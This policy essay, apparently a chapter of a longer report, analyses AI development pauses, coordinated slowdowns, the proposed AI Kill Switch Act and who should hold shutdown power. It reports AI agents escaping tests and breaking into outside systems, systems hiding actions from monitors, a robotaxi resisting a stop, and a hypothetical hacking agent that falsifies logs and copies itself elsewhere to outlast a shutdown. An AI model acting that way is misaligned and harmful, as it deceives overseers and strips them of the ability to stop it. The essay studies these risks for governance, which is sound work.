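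*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how the influence in the fourth step is supposed to work. Amodei asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it works better for a company in the lead.

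These steps are plausible, but they don't all apply to every pause. A short one like OpenAI's would hardly change who is ahead, and researchers would still have their existing models. Amodei now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. If so, a developer that stopped today would have plenty to study, and the third step would be a serious problem only after a long halt. Amodei also concedes that a company can have some of this influence without being in the lead.

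### Replies to the argument

A leading developer helps its rivals by showing them what is possible, and they can learn from its products and hire its staff. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If the leader stops, its followers have less to copy and may slow down too, so a six-month pause might shrink its lead by less than six months. This reply is strongest when the leader is far ahead, because a rival that is almost level can find the next improvement itself.

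A halt can also prompt others to act. Competitors sometimes copy a safety measure that looks burdensome, as they did when policies like Anthropic's spread in 2023, though writing a policy is much easier than stopping. Restraint can get a government's attention as well. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts how Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit old security flaws, which pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper. The result was mixed for Anthropic, because a developer that raises the alarm can't control what the government does next, and in June the same administration forced the company to withdraw Fable 5.

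Another reply is that every developer can call itself the careful one. The blogger So8res (2026) similarly says in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that the leaders of AI companies admit superintelligent machines might destroy humanity, and excuse building them on the grounds that they can race more safely than the competition. He is unsure whether this excuse is ever good enough, but thinks anyone who relies on it must do everything possible to change the circumstances that force them to race.

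On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety and others published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". Its central charge is that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control yet "races to build it first" (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitment to pause alone. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the centre's own newsletter, that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners. The share sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

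Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the statement's signatories included Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Beff Jezos, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. People with such different views could agree that Anthropic's reputation for safety is undeserved without agreeing that it should stop. The statement is therefore weak evidence that a pause would help, but better evidence that Anthropic can't settle the matter by calling itself careful, especially when investors have just paid it $81 billion to continue its work.

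Anthropic may still be more careful than its rivals. Amodei describes Anthropic's incidents as similar to the Hugging Face attack but less severe, which fits what the two companies have disclosed. However, a developer's incidents depend partly on luck and on which tests it ran.

### A worked example of a race

A small model shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose that a careful developer and a less careful rival are racing to build a very powerful AI system, and that whichever arrives first determines the risk of a catastrophic accident. Let q be the chance that the careful developer is first, a its accident risk and b the rival's. The total risk is then

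qa + (1 − q)b.

The figures in the table are invented.

| Situation | q | a | b | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pauses | 70% | 10% | 20% | 13.0% |
| The careful developer pauses alone | 40% | 6% | 20% | 14.4% |
| The rival matches the pause | 70% | 6% | 10% | 7.2% |

A pause makes the careful developer's own system much safer, but total risk still rises if that developer pauses alone. In the first section's test, R is greater than L, so the pause would be harmful even if C were zero. This is a numerical version of Anthropic's argument.

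If the rival matches the pause, the order is unchanged, the rival's risk halves and the total risk falls by 5.8 percentage points. An unmatched pause raises it by only 1.4 points. Let m be the chance that the rival matches. The pause lowers the total risk if

7.2m + 14.4(1 − m) < 13,

which is true when m is above about 19%. A careful developer should therefore sometimes pause first even if it thinks its rival will probably not follow.

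The conclusion is sensitive to the other figures as well:

- If the rival's risk is 40% instead of 20%, matching has to be at least 46% likely, assuming it still halves the rival's risk.
- If the rival's risk is below about 15%, pausing alone lowers the total risk even if nobody follows.
- With the original risks, pausing alone also helps if the careful developer keeps more than a 50% chance of being first. A short pause, or one that slows the rival too, might achieve that.
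- If developers don't use the time to make their systems safer, even a matched pause achieves nothing. That was Amodei's objection in 2023.

Now suppose, in the same model, that both developers believe they are the careful one. Each thinks the table describes its situation, so each refuses to pause alone, but they can't both be right. Suppose each really has an accident risk of 15%, and pausing would cut the pauser's risk by two-fifths, to 9%. If one paused alone and its chance of being first fell to 40%, the total risk would fall from 15% to 12.6%, so both developers would have refused a pause that made everyone safer.

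A more basic assumption is that only the first powerful system matters. This could be true if that system changed the world so much that later ones hardly counted, but it poorly describes the accidents so far. OpenAI and Anthropic both had agents break into outside systems during tests, and neither company's accidents prevented the other's. If each developer can independently cause a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 28% when neither pauses and 24.8% when only the careful one does, so pausing alone helps regardless of who is ahead.

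Nobody knows the accident risks, because no such catastrophe has happened and developers' estimates rest on judgement. According to So8res, when an interviewer asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, the closest he came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong is "not all that high". Nobody knows how much a pause would reduce the risk either. Outsiders can roughly guess who is ahead, but developers keep their strongest models private.

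The chance that a rival would match a pause is also unknown, though there is a little evidence. Anthropic slowed some training in the same summer as OpenAI, but it had also found problems with its own models, so it may not have been responding to OpenAI. In September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had escaped again. But short pauses after an incident are weak evidence of whether a rival would match a long pause in a close race.

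### Agreeing to pause together

A coordinated pause avoids much of this uncertainty, because developers agree on it beforehand. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four versions for dealing with models that fail tests for dangerous capabilities:

1. Each developer decides voluntarily whether to pause, under pressure from the public.
2. Developers agree collectively to pause under certain conditions.
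3. The developers share one auditor, and all pause if any of their models fails.
4. The law requires them to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

The first version changes the race little. In the others, a developer that finds a problem no longer has to fall behind because of it, which also makes developers more willing to look for problems.

All four versions rely on clear test results, which Anthropic has since found hard to obtain. An agreement therefore needs a rule for ambiguous results, because without one the developers would probably all carry on. For example, they could pause the affected work for 30 days while the auditor investigates, and resume if the auditor has found nothing by then.

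A developer could also announce on its own that it will pause if certain rivals do. It gives up nothing if they refuse. But if three companies each promise to stop once the other two have stopped, none of them ever will. They could solve this by each promising to pause on the same date if all three have signed the pledge by then. They would still need a way to check that nobody was cheating.

In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked for something similar in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which called on the US government to support an international effort to build the means of slowing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counts more than 1,300 signatories. It summarises their case as three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and the option to slow down is a good way to address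 them. The signatories did not demand an immediate pause. Building the ability to slow down is worthwhile even for someone who thinks it is too early to use it, because a system for checking compliance would take too long to set up in a crisis.

The letter cites "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company can slow down alone. Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does. That is accurate if the companies care mainly about money. But if the careful developer in the worked example cares only about the total risk, it would prefer to join a pause its rival has already begun, because joining would cut the risk from 10% to 7.2%. Such a developer needs only confidence that its rival has stopped, which inspectors could provide. A government would also need penalties to change the behaviour of a company that would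 cheat for profit.

### Amodei's September plan and the replies

On September 12 Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Two things had convinced him: AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar motives could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
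2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking compliance.

He specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Companies would take longer to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. The first step is well chosen, because an agreement to slow down is of little use if nobody can see what the companies are doing. That step also gives up hardly any of a developer's lead, so Anthropic could take it alone.

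The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, adds that Microsoft's chief executive supported the idea, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had disagreed two days earlier. The companies that voiced support gave up very little by doing so, since none of them had yet agreed to a particular limit.

Some critics objected to who was asking for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning. A slowdown that keeps companies in the same order is very convenient for the one in front. In the worked example, though, keeping that order is part of what makes a matched pause safer. But it also gives companies further back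 less reason to agree, and they may want something in return.

Others objected that the plan would help China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump, who has dismissed calls to regulate AI. If only American companies slow down, the United States is halting unilaterally, and the same arguments apply. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. A delay of a few weeks would preserve most of that lead, but the extra year or two Amodei hopes for could eliminate it unless China also slowed down. Amodei proposes negotiating with China while maintaining US restrictions on exports of advanced technology to preserve the lead in the meantime. IFP recommends that the two governments use their existing talks to draw up joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

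### The antitrust lawsuit

Competition law is a more immediate obstacle, as *Coordinated Pausing* warned in 2023. On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They argue that the leaders' public statements amounted to a deal to slow down, and that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The complaint also cites the employees' July letter as an early sign of coordination. The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers across the country.

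They complain that the companies agreed to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but they do not object to a company slowing down on its own. If they win, a developer could legally pause alone, which Anthropic considers self-defeating, but developers could not legally agree to pause together, which Anthropic thinks would work.

It is far from obvious that the plaintiffs should win, because an essay and some approving replies set no date, limit or penalty, and each company remained free to release whatever it liked. But the plaintiffs have identified a real danger. Companies that agree to slow down could also use the agreement to keep prices high or hold back smaller competitors, and outsiders might struggle to tell this from caution.

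Amodei had foreseen the problem and wrote that the government should mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. He wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for these talks. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a different way to organise safety talks.

Legislation would avoid most of the difficulty. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. If the law sets the pace, as in the fourth version of coordinated pausing, the companies don't need to agree on it among themselves. A court or regulator can also apply the same rule to a company that would never have joined a voluntary agreement.

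### Amodei's November proposals

On November 30 Amodei outlined such a law. Its five parts are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the most advanced models. The speed limit would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This promise is much vaguer than the one Anthropic dropped in February, because it includes no test, threshold or date.

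The speed limit is probably the most useful part in a crisis where nobody can decide. During the wait, the new model stays out of AI research by default, and nobody has to prove that it is dangerous. Because the wait has a fixed length, a stalled committee can't turn it into an indefinite halt. But the wait may end before the evaluators understand the model. A better rule might let them extend it once, for a limited time and with published reasons.

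Anthropic has already begun to restrain itself again. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic is running a 14-day version of the speed limit internally. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up.

These are unilateral steps, taken nine months after Anthropic decided that it could not promise to pause alone. They don't quite contradict that decision, because two weeks is a short wait and a company that pauses only releases can keep training and studying stronger models. It loses some sales and influence, but its researchers keep their access. The longer wait could make a company lose its lead, and Amodei wants the law to impose that wait on everybody. A developer that is afraid to halt alone can still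 do quite a lot alone if it chooses steps that barely affect the race.

The law may be a long way off. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic, and *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic would indeed find it easier than a small competitor to comply with the rules, since it already partly follows them. Congress could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the prospects could improve in January, when the Democrats take control of both houses, though the White House may still oppose them.

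## Kill-switch laws and the harm an emergency shutdown can do

Amodei's proposals mainly address how fast companies develop new models. Another bill before Congress would let the government stop a model that is already running. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Perez, it is the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

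### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut down the whole system. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order any of these steps in an emergency.

The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million of computing, at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

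An emergency order would work like this:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident.
3. The company preserves the model's weights and operating data, tells users how the order affects them, and confirms that it has complied.
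4. The department checks this by audit or inspection, and the Secretary reports to Congress.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer.
6. The company can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days.

A covered incident is any of the following, if it happens outside structured testing:

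- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage;
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

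Under the bill, the Secretary can use the power only after finding that an incident has already happened. This is narrower than the description in POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), which said the power covered models that the government "deems too dangerous". Perez criticises the requirement because officials who expected a disaster tomorrow could not use the power today. But only the second kind of incident requires actual harm, so if a model hid its actions from a monitor, the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt.

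The other three kinds also have no minimum size. A coding agent that quietly works around a restriction to finish its task is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and agents do this fairly often. The bill also sets no standard of proof. A Secretary who wanted to find a covered incident could probably find one in most months, so the main protection against overuse is the requirement that the response be proportionate.

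The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting the model. If the Secretary does not answer the company's petition within five days, the bill treats the petition as refused, so the model stays off by default. Under the bill, only the company can petition or sue, which leaves out others who rely on the model, such as a hospital.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's annualised revenue is more than $65 billion, or about $178 million a day, so the largest fine would take about 11% of its revenue. A rich company could afford that for a while, though the government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

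### Incidents the bill would miss

The attack that prompted the bill might not have been a covered incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a structured test and used a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to third parties. The bill exempts red-teaming, which it defines as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents reached the internet. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining the term.

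The revenue threshold creates a similar gap for new models. When the government acted against Fable 5, the model was three days old and had earned nothing in the previous calendar year. If the $500 million must come from the model itself, the bill would exempt every developer's newest system, which is usually its most capable. The department could correct this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year.

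The bill would give companies 15 days to report a covered incident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. If the Secretary heard about a similar attack 15 days later, he or she could do little except prevent the next one. California requires developers to disclose an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York will do the same from 2027. Neither state's law lets the officials who receive the report stop the model, and the officials who could stop it under the bill might hear about the incident later than the state does.

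The bill also gives companies a long time to repair shutdown mechanisms that don't work. If a violation results from a technical defect, a company that fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it has not broken the law.

Even so, the requirement to build shutdown mechanisms is the strongest part of the bill. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argues that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a malfunctioning system. Having a way to stop a model does far less harm than stopping it, so the requirement is worthwhile even if officials rarely use the emergency power.

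In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18, so he will be well placed to try again if the bill fails. He also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. The rival FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers to report incidents or submit to outside audits. One of its sponsors has since published an outline that would keep the stricter state laws.

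### The backup clause

An order to stop a model could harm the people who rely on it, and one clause of the bill accounts for this. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the Secretary must consider requiring a graduated set of measures, including slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving any operation that relies on it to "a backup system or an earlier version" of the model. The Secretary must also consider the risk that such a measure would disrupt critical infrastructure.

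The Secretary has to consider the fallback but does not have to require it. The clause also applies to writing the rules, not to issuing emergency orders. An emergency order has to be proportionate to the incident, but nothing in the emergency section requires the Secretary to weigh the harm the order would do. In terms of the first section's test, the bill requires the Secretary to consider p and L in an emergency but leaves C to a rule that officials may have written a year earlier.

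A simple amendment would require every emergency order to address both the fallback and the risk to infrastructure. The Secretary might still have to decide within an hour, with poor information about who uses the model. It would help if the largest companies kept an up-to-date list of customers for whom a sudden stop would be dangerous.

The bill also puts the duty only on the company that supplies the model. Suppose a water utility uses a model to control its pumps. If the government orders the model shut down, the developer can send the utility's requests to an earlier version, much as Anthropic sent risky requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. This works if the earlier version can do the job and doesn't have the same fault. If both versions learned the same bad behaviour in training, the utility needs people who can run the pumps by hand, and the developer can't supply them.

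Perez therefore proposes a separate duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum of service during an AI interruption, such as triaging patients, authorising payments or keeping water flowing. Existing US continuity rules for these sectors cover emergencies and recovery, but none requires an organisation to be able to work without AI. He would also require the supervising authority to plan for an interruption, because if it used a model to coordinate its emergency response, ordering that model off would disable its own tools.

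Until a law imposes such a duty, customers have to arrange their own protection. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the bill has raised concerns about business continuity, and TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* advises technology managers to cover shutdowns in their contracts with suppliers. A contract can secure notice or a refund, but staff such as nurses would still need training to work without the system.

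### SB 1047 and the laws already in force

California nearly had a shutdown law two years earlier. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative under their control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability in some circumstances.

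SB 1047 was also the first American proposal to address the harm a shutdown could do. When shutting a model down, a developer would have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, which the federal bill does not require. It would also have had to state in advance the conditions under which it would shut a model down. But SB 1047 left the decision to the developer, which loses money when it stops a model and could cite the risk to critical infrastructure as a reason to keep it running.

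California's current law, SB 53, requires developers to report serious safety incidents but gives nobody the power to stop a model. Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the engineers' approach. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state, and the company that builds the system has to provide for one without always knowing what its customers will connect to it. If the system is halted, leaving cases in a queue for staff might be safe when it assesses loans, but not when it ranks emergency patients.

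No public authority can press the EU's stop button. A company must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. National authorities can require a supplier to withdraw or recall a system, and the European Commission can do the same for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, but these powers are closer to a product recall than to an emergency stop.

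| Law or bill | Who can order or carry out the stop | What triggers it | How it treats the harm of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The Secretary of Homeland Security orders, the company carries out | A covered incident has occurred | The Secretary considers it when writing rules |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | Conditions the developer sets in advance | The developer must take disruption to critical infrastructure into account |
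| EU AI Act (in force) | The person overseeing the system, or the organisation using it | Reason to think that using it presents a risk | The halt must end in an undefined "safe state" |
| South Korea's informatisation law (in force) | The head of any central government agency can require it | Imminent harm to life or body | The recipient can refuse for good cause |

Korea's trigger is clear, and its "good cause" exception lets someone object if they know about a dangerous side effect. But any agency head can make the request, and the law doesn't specify which one should. In an emergency, each might reasonably wait for another to act.

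Perez surveyed forty such instruments, including laws, standards, international agreements and companies' own policies. Seven contain binding stopping requirements, and these come from the EU, California, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only three of the seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation. California's requirement concerns labelling rather than emergencies. A developer must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

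None of the forty fully settles how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. Perez identifies at least six places where someone can interrupt an agent, from the model itself to the power supply. If nobody coordinates these interruptions, a payment the model has already ordered may still go through. If someone cuts the power before saving the logs, investigators may never learn what went wrong. If nobody has authority to approve a restart, a harmless model could stay off for months, or an impatient company could restart a dangerous one.

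### How often people leave harmful AI running

The worry that officials will use emergency powers too readily is still mostly about the future. In the incidents recorded so far, people have far more often left harmful AI running. Perez's study found no stop of any kind in 972 of 1,213 cases, or about 80%.

Perez took the cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He set 80 aside for developing his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. They recorded what stopped each system and, if nothing did, whether anything could have. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. Where the models disagreed, he applied rules he had set beforehand or decided the case himself.

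When somebody did stop a system, it was seldom with anything like a kill switch. In the 241 cases with a stop:

- companies or other private organisations withdrew the system in 76;
- regulators or other officials ordered the stop in 58;
- courts ordered it in 41;
- platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34;
- a technical cut-off inside the system worked in 32.

In 340 of the other 972 cases, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez judged that legal authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126. He did not judge a stop impossible in principle in any case.

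The harm a shutdown can do is a poor excuse for most of these failures. In 568 of the 632 cases where something was missing, the harm was informational, economic or societal. Typical examples included deepfakes and fraud. One case was COMPAS, a program that American courts used in bail and sentencing decisions for years after critics had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. Judges could have gone back to deciding without it. Stopping systems like these would not have cut off anyone's water or medical care, so C was probably small in most cases, and the presumption in favour of stopping should have applied.

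The 80% figure still needs careful reading, because Perez does not count withdrawing a system as a stop if the harm was already complete. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry and killed its driver within moments. Weeks later a security robot in a Californian shopping mall knocked into a small child and kept going, and the mall took its robots off patrol within days. Both count as cases with no stop, although nobody in either case saw an ongoing harm and decided to let it continue.

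The classification is also uncertain. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. When Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases they had agreed on, he changed five. The main result, that 80% of incidents had no stop, still seems robust. The figure was 82.6% among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically without correction, and resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise the overall figure to about 86%.

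The finding about legal authority is less reliable. Perez decided in advance to treat harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, and Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Someone who thinks the real obstacle is that nobody can reliably detect such content would classify many of those 331 cases as technical.

The database's largest omission is successful stops. If an engineer notices a problem and switches the system off before it hurts anyone, there is usually nothing to report. Suppose that in 600 of 1,000 dangerous situations, people stop the system early and nobody hears about it. The other 400 enter the database, including 80 in which people also stopped the system. The database would show no stop in 80% of its cases, but the rate across all 1,000 situations would be 32%. The database includes some near-misses but labels them too inconsistently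 for anyone to correct for this.

It probably also leaves out cases where shutting a system down was the mistake. The catalogue collects incidents in which an AI system helped cause harm. If a patient suffered because officials wrongly shut a system down, few people would think to report that as an AI incident. The study is good evidence that people often leave harmful systems running, but it can't show how often a shutdown does more harm than good.

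The record also contains few systems like the ones that worry Congress. About 10% of the incidents involved systems that acted with limited supervision. Most of those systems caused physical harm, and many were vehicles or robots. Only two incidents involved a system resisting a stop. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco.

In 30 of the 35 cases where one of these more autonomous systems could have been stopped but something was missing, the missing element was technology. This supports the federal bill's requirement that companies build shutdown mechanisms. The bill's emergency power would have made little difference to most of the other incidents, because few would have met its thresholds. For example, a person with a deepfake of themselves online needs a quick way to have it removed, and shutting down a large model would be far too drastic a way to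 do that.

### Cutting the electricity

People often suggest that if everything else failed, the authorities could simply pull the plug. Colgan and colleagues examined this option at Brown University and concluded that US officials couldn't lawfully do it fast enough. They place it last on a ladder of six responses:

1. The developer or the company using the system monitors it, but the system may conceal what it is doing.
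2. They disconnect it from networks and revoke its passwords, but it may have passwords nobody knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model, but copies may be running on other people's machines.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the site, but may be unwilling or impossible to reach.
5. The government makes network companies disconnect the site, but has to reach all of them, and a single missed connection is a problem.
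6. A utility or grid operator cuts the power, but backup generators may keep the site running.

Colgan and colleagues think cutting power would matter most for a moderately dangerous system on hardware that someone can locate, rather than in a civilisation-wide emergency, when officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model and adapts it for commercial hacking work. The agent runs in rented space in a shared data centre. Over several weeks it breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extorting money while feeding the firm false logs. The model's developer has no control over the adapted version, so the developer can't switch it off.

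The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not help here. Its orders go to companies that earn at least $500 million from the technology, so a mid-sized firm would not receive one. The developer might receive one but couldn't carry it out. The bill doesn't cover data centres or electricity suppliers, though Perez thinks an emergency law should cover data centres and other infrastructure operators.

If the private companies refused to act, officials would mostly have to go through the courts, which takes time. They would first have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot. Officials would also need to agree that the situation was serious enough to act, and an agent that can falsify logs or deceive its operators would make that harder. Colgan and colleagues note that a capable system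 could deliberately cause all of these delays.

Cutting power is also the least precise option on the ladder. Many firms rent space in a shared data centre, so a cut aimed at one tenant threatens all of them, perhaps including a hospital's records system or a payment company. Neighbouring buildings on the same line lose power too. A shop or clinic next door may have no generator, so a badly planned cut could black it out while the data centre's backup generators kept the agent running.

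In the first section's terms, cutting power can therefore have both a high C and a high R. The residual loss is high even if the site shuts down, because any copy of the agent running elsewhere could still use the stolen passwords. Colgan and colleagues admit that an agent able to re-establish itself on other computers faster than officials can act would probably defeat the whole approach. Cutting power is still worth planning for, because a hardware site may have no cooperative owner. But a plan should start with the operator switching off particular machines under a court order prepared in advance.

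The same problem arises with any stop that needs several firms to cooperate. When the Conficker worm began spreading in 2008, antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers formed a group to contain it. A participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do" (quoted in Perez). Voluntary cooperation might work again, but a firm that hosts a profitable agent has more reason to hesitate than a registry asked to block a worm. Perez wants a law requiring all the firms needed for a stop to sign up to a plan before anyone deploys the agent.

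### Who should hold the power

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have been dangerously unclear about who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

The developer understands the system best and can act within minutes. But it loses revenue by stopping, and its own tests are usually the main evidence about whether it should stop. In nearly all the instruments Perez surveyed, the law relies on information from the company it regulates. The people who use a system often see its failures first. Under the EU's Act, a hospital that finds a fault must stop using the system, but has no say in whether others keep using it.

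A government can act for people who are not the developer's customers, and it can compel a company that refuses. It can also abuse this power. In August a federal judge found that the US government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a cabinet secretary a new way to shut down that company's products, with no time limit. The Secretary would have to consult two other officials, but both serve the president and neither could block an order. Public pressure could also make an official act too quickly. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which half of US adults wanted to pause AI development.

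One answer is to involve two bodies, such as the department and an independent panel of experts. The effect then depends on whether either can order a stop alone or both have to agree. Suppose each body, working independently, would fail to stop a system in 20% of real emergencies and has a 5% chance each year of ordering a shutdown it shouldn't.

| Who has to order the stop | Chance of missing a real emergency | Chance of a wrongful shutdown each year |
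|---|---|---|
| One body | 20% | 5% |
| Either of two bodies | 4% | about 10% |
| Both bodies together | 36% | 0.25% |

Whether to let either body order a shutdown alone or require both to agree depends on how much harm a wrongful shutdown does. If there is a 2% chance of an emergency each year and missing one would do 1,000 units of harm, letting either body act is better when a wrongful shutdown does less than about 67 units. Above that, requiring both is better. So either body could suspend a single account or disable one feature, but shutting down a model that hospitals and utilities use would require both.

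These numbers are invented, and the two bodies would not be independent if both relied on the developer's report. Outside evaluators with their own access to the model would help reduce that reliance. Requiring both bodies to agree is also dangerous if they could deadlock during a fast-moving disaster. The law could let one body order a broad shutdown for a day or two, after which the model would restart unless the other body had agreed to the shutdown.

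Software could also be allowed to trigger some shutdowns. OpenAI told Axios that it aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". This makes sense for a test inside the company, where stopping does little harm and staff may be asleep, but much less for a widely used public model, because one faulty detector could cut off millions of people at once.

Attackers will want to use the shutdown power, whoever holds it. A criminal who could fake a shutdown order could switch off a hospital's systems without breaking into the hospital. Perez therefore argues that the system has to verify who issued an order and whether they had the authority, using a mechanism that the agent can't control. Verification adds a step to every shutdown, so companies would need to test in advance that a genuine order gets through quickly.

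Perez would also require every emergency order to state its reasons, identify the activity to stop, limit disruption to other users and set conditions for restarting. Each order would expire after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary. The expiry would reverse the default in the AI Kill Switch Act, under which an official can keep a model off by doing nothing.

If a shutdown order has an expiry date, a dangerous model might come back just because officials missed a deadline. The law could prevent this by having restrictions take effect when the order expires, instead of allowing a full restart. For example, approved customers such as hospitals could get the model back under close monitoring, while everyone else used an earlier version until officials made a decision.

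## How the safer default differs for training, deployment and escalation

The safer default depends largely on who relies on the activity and what can replace it. OpenAI's training pause lasted two weeks and the suspension of Fable 5 nearly three, but only the suspension took a working tool away from customers. The table separates new releases from models already in use, and warnings from broad measures such as shutting down a data centre, because the harm differs so much within each pair.

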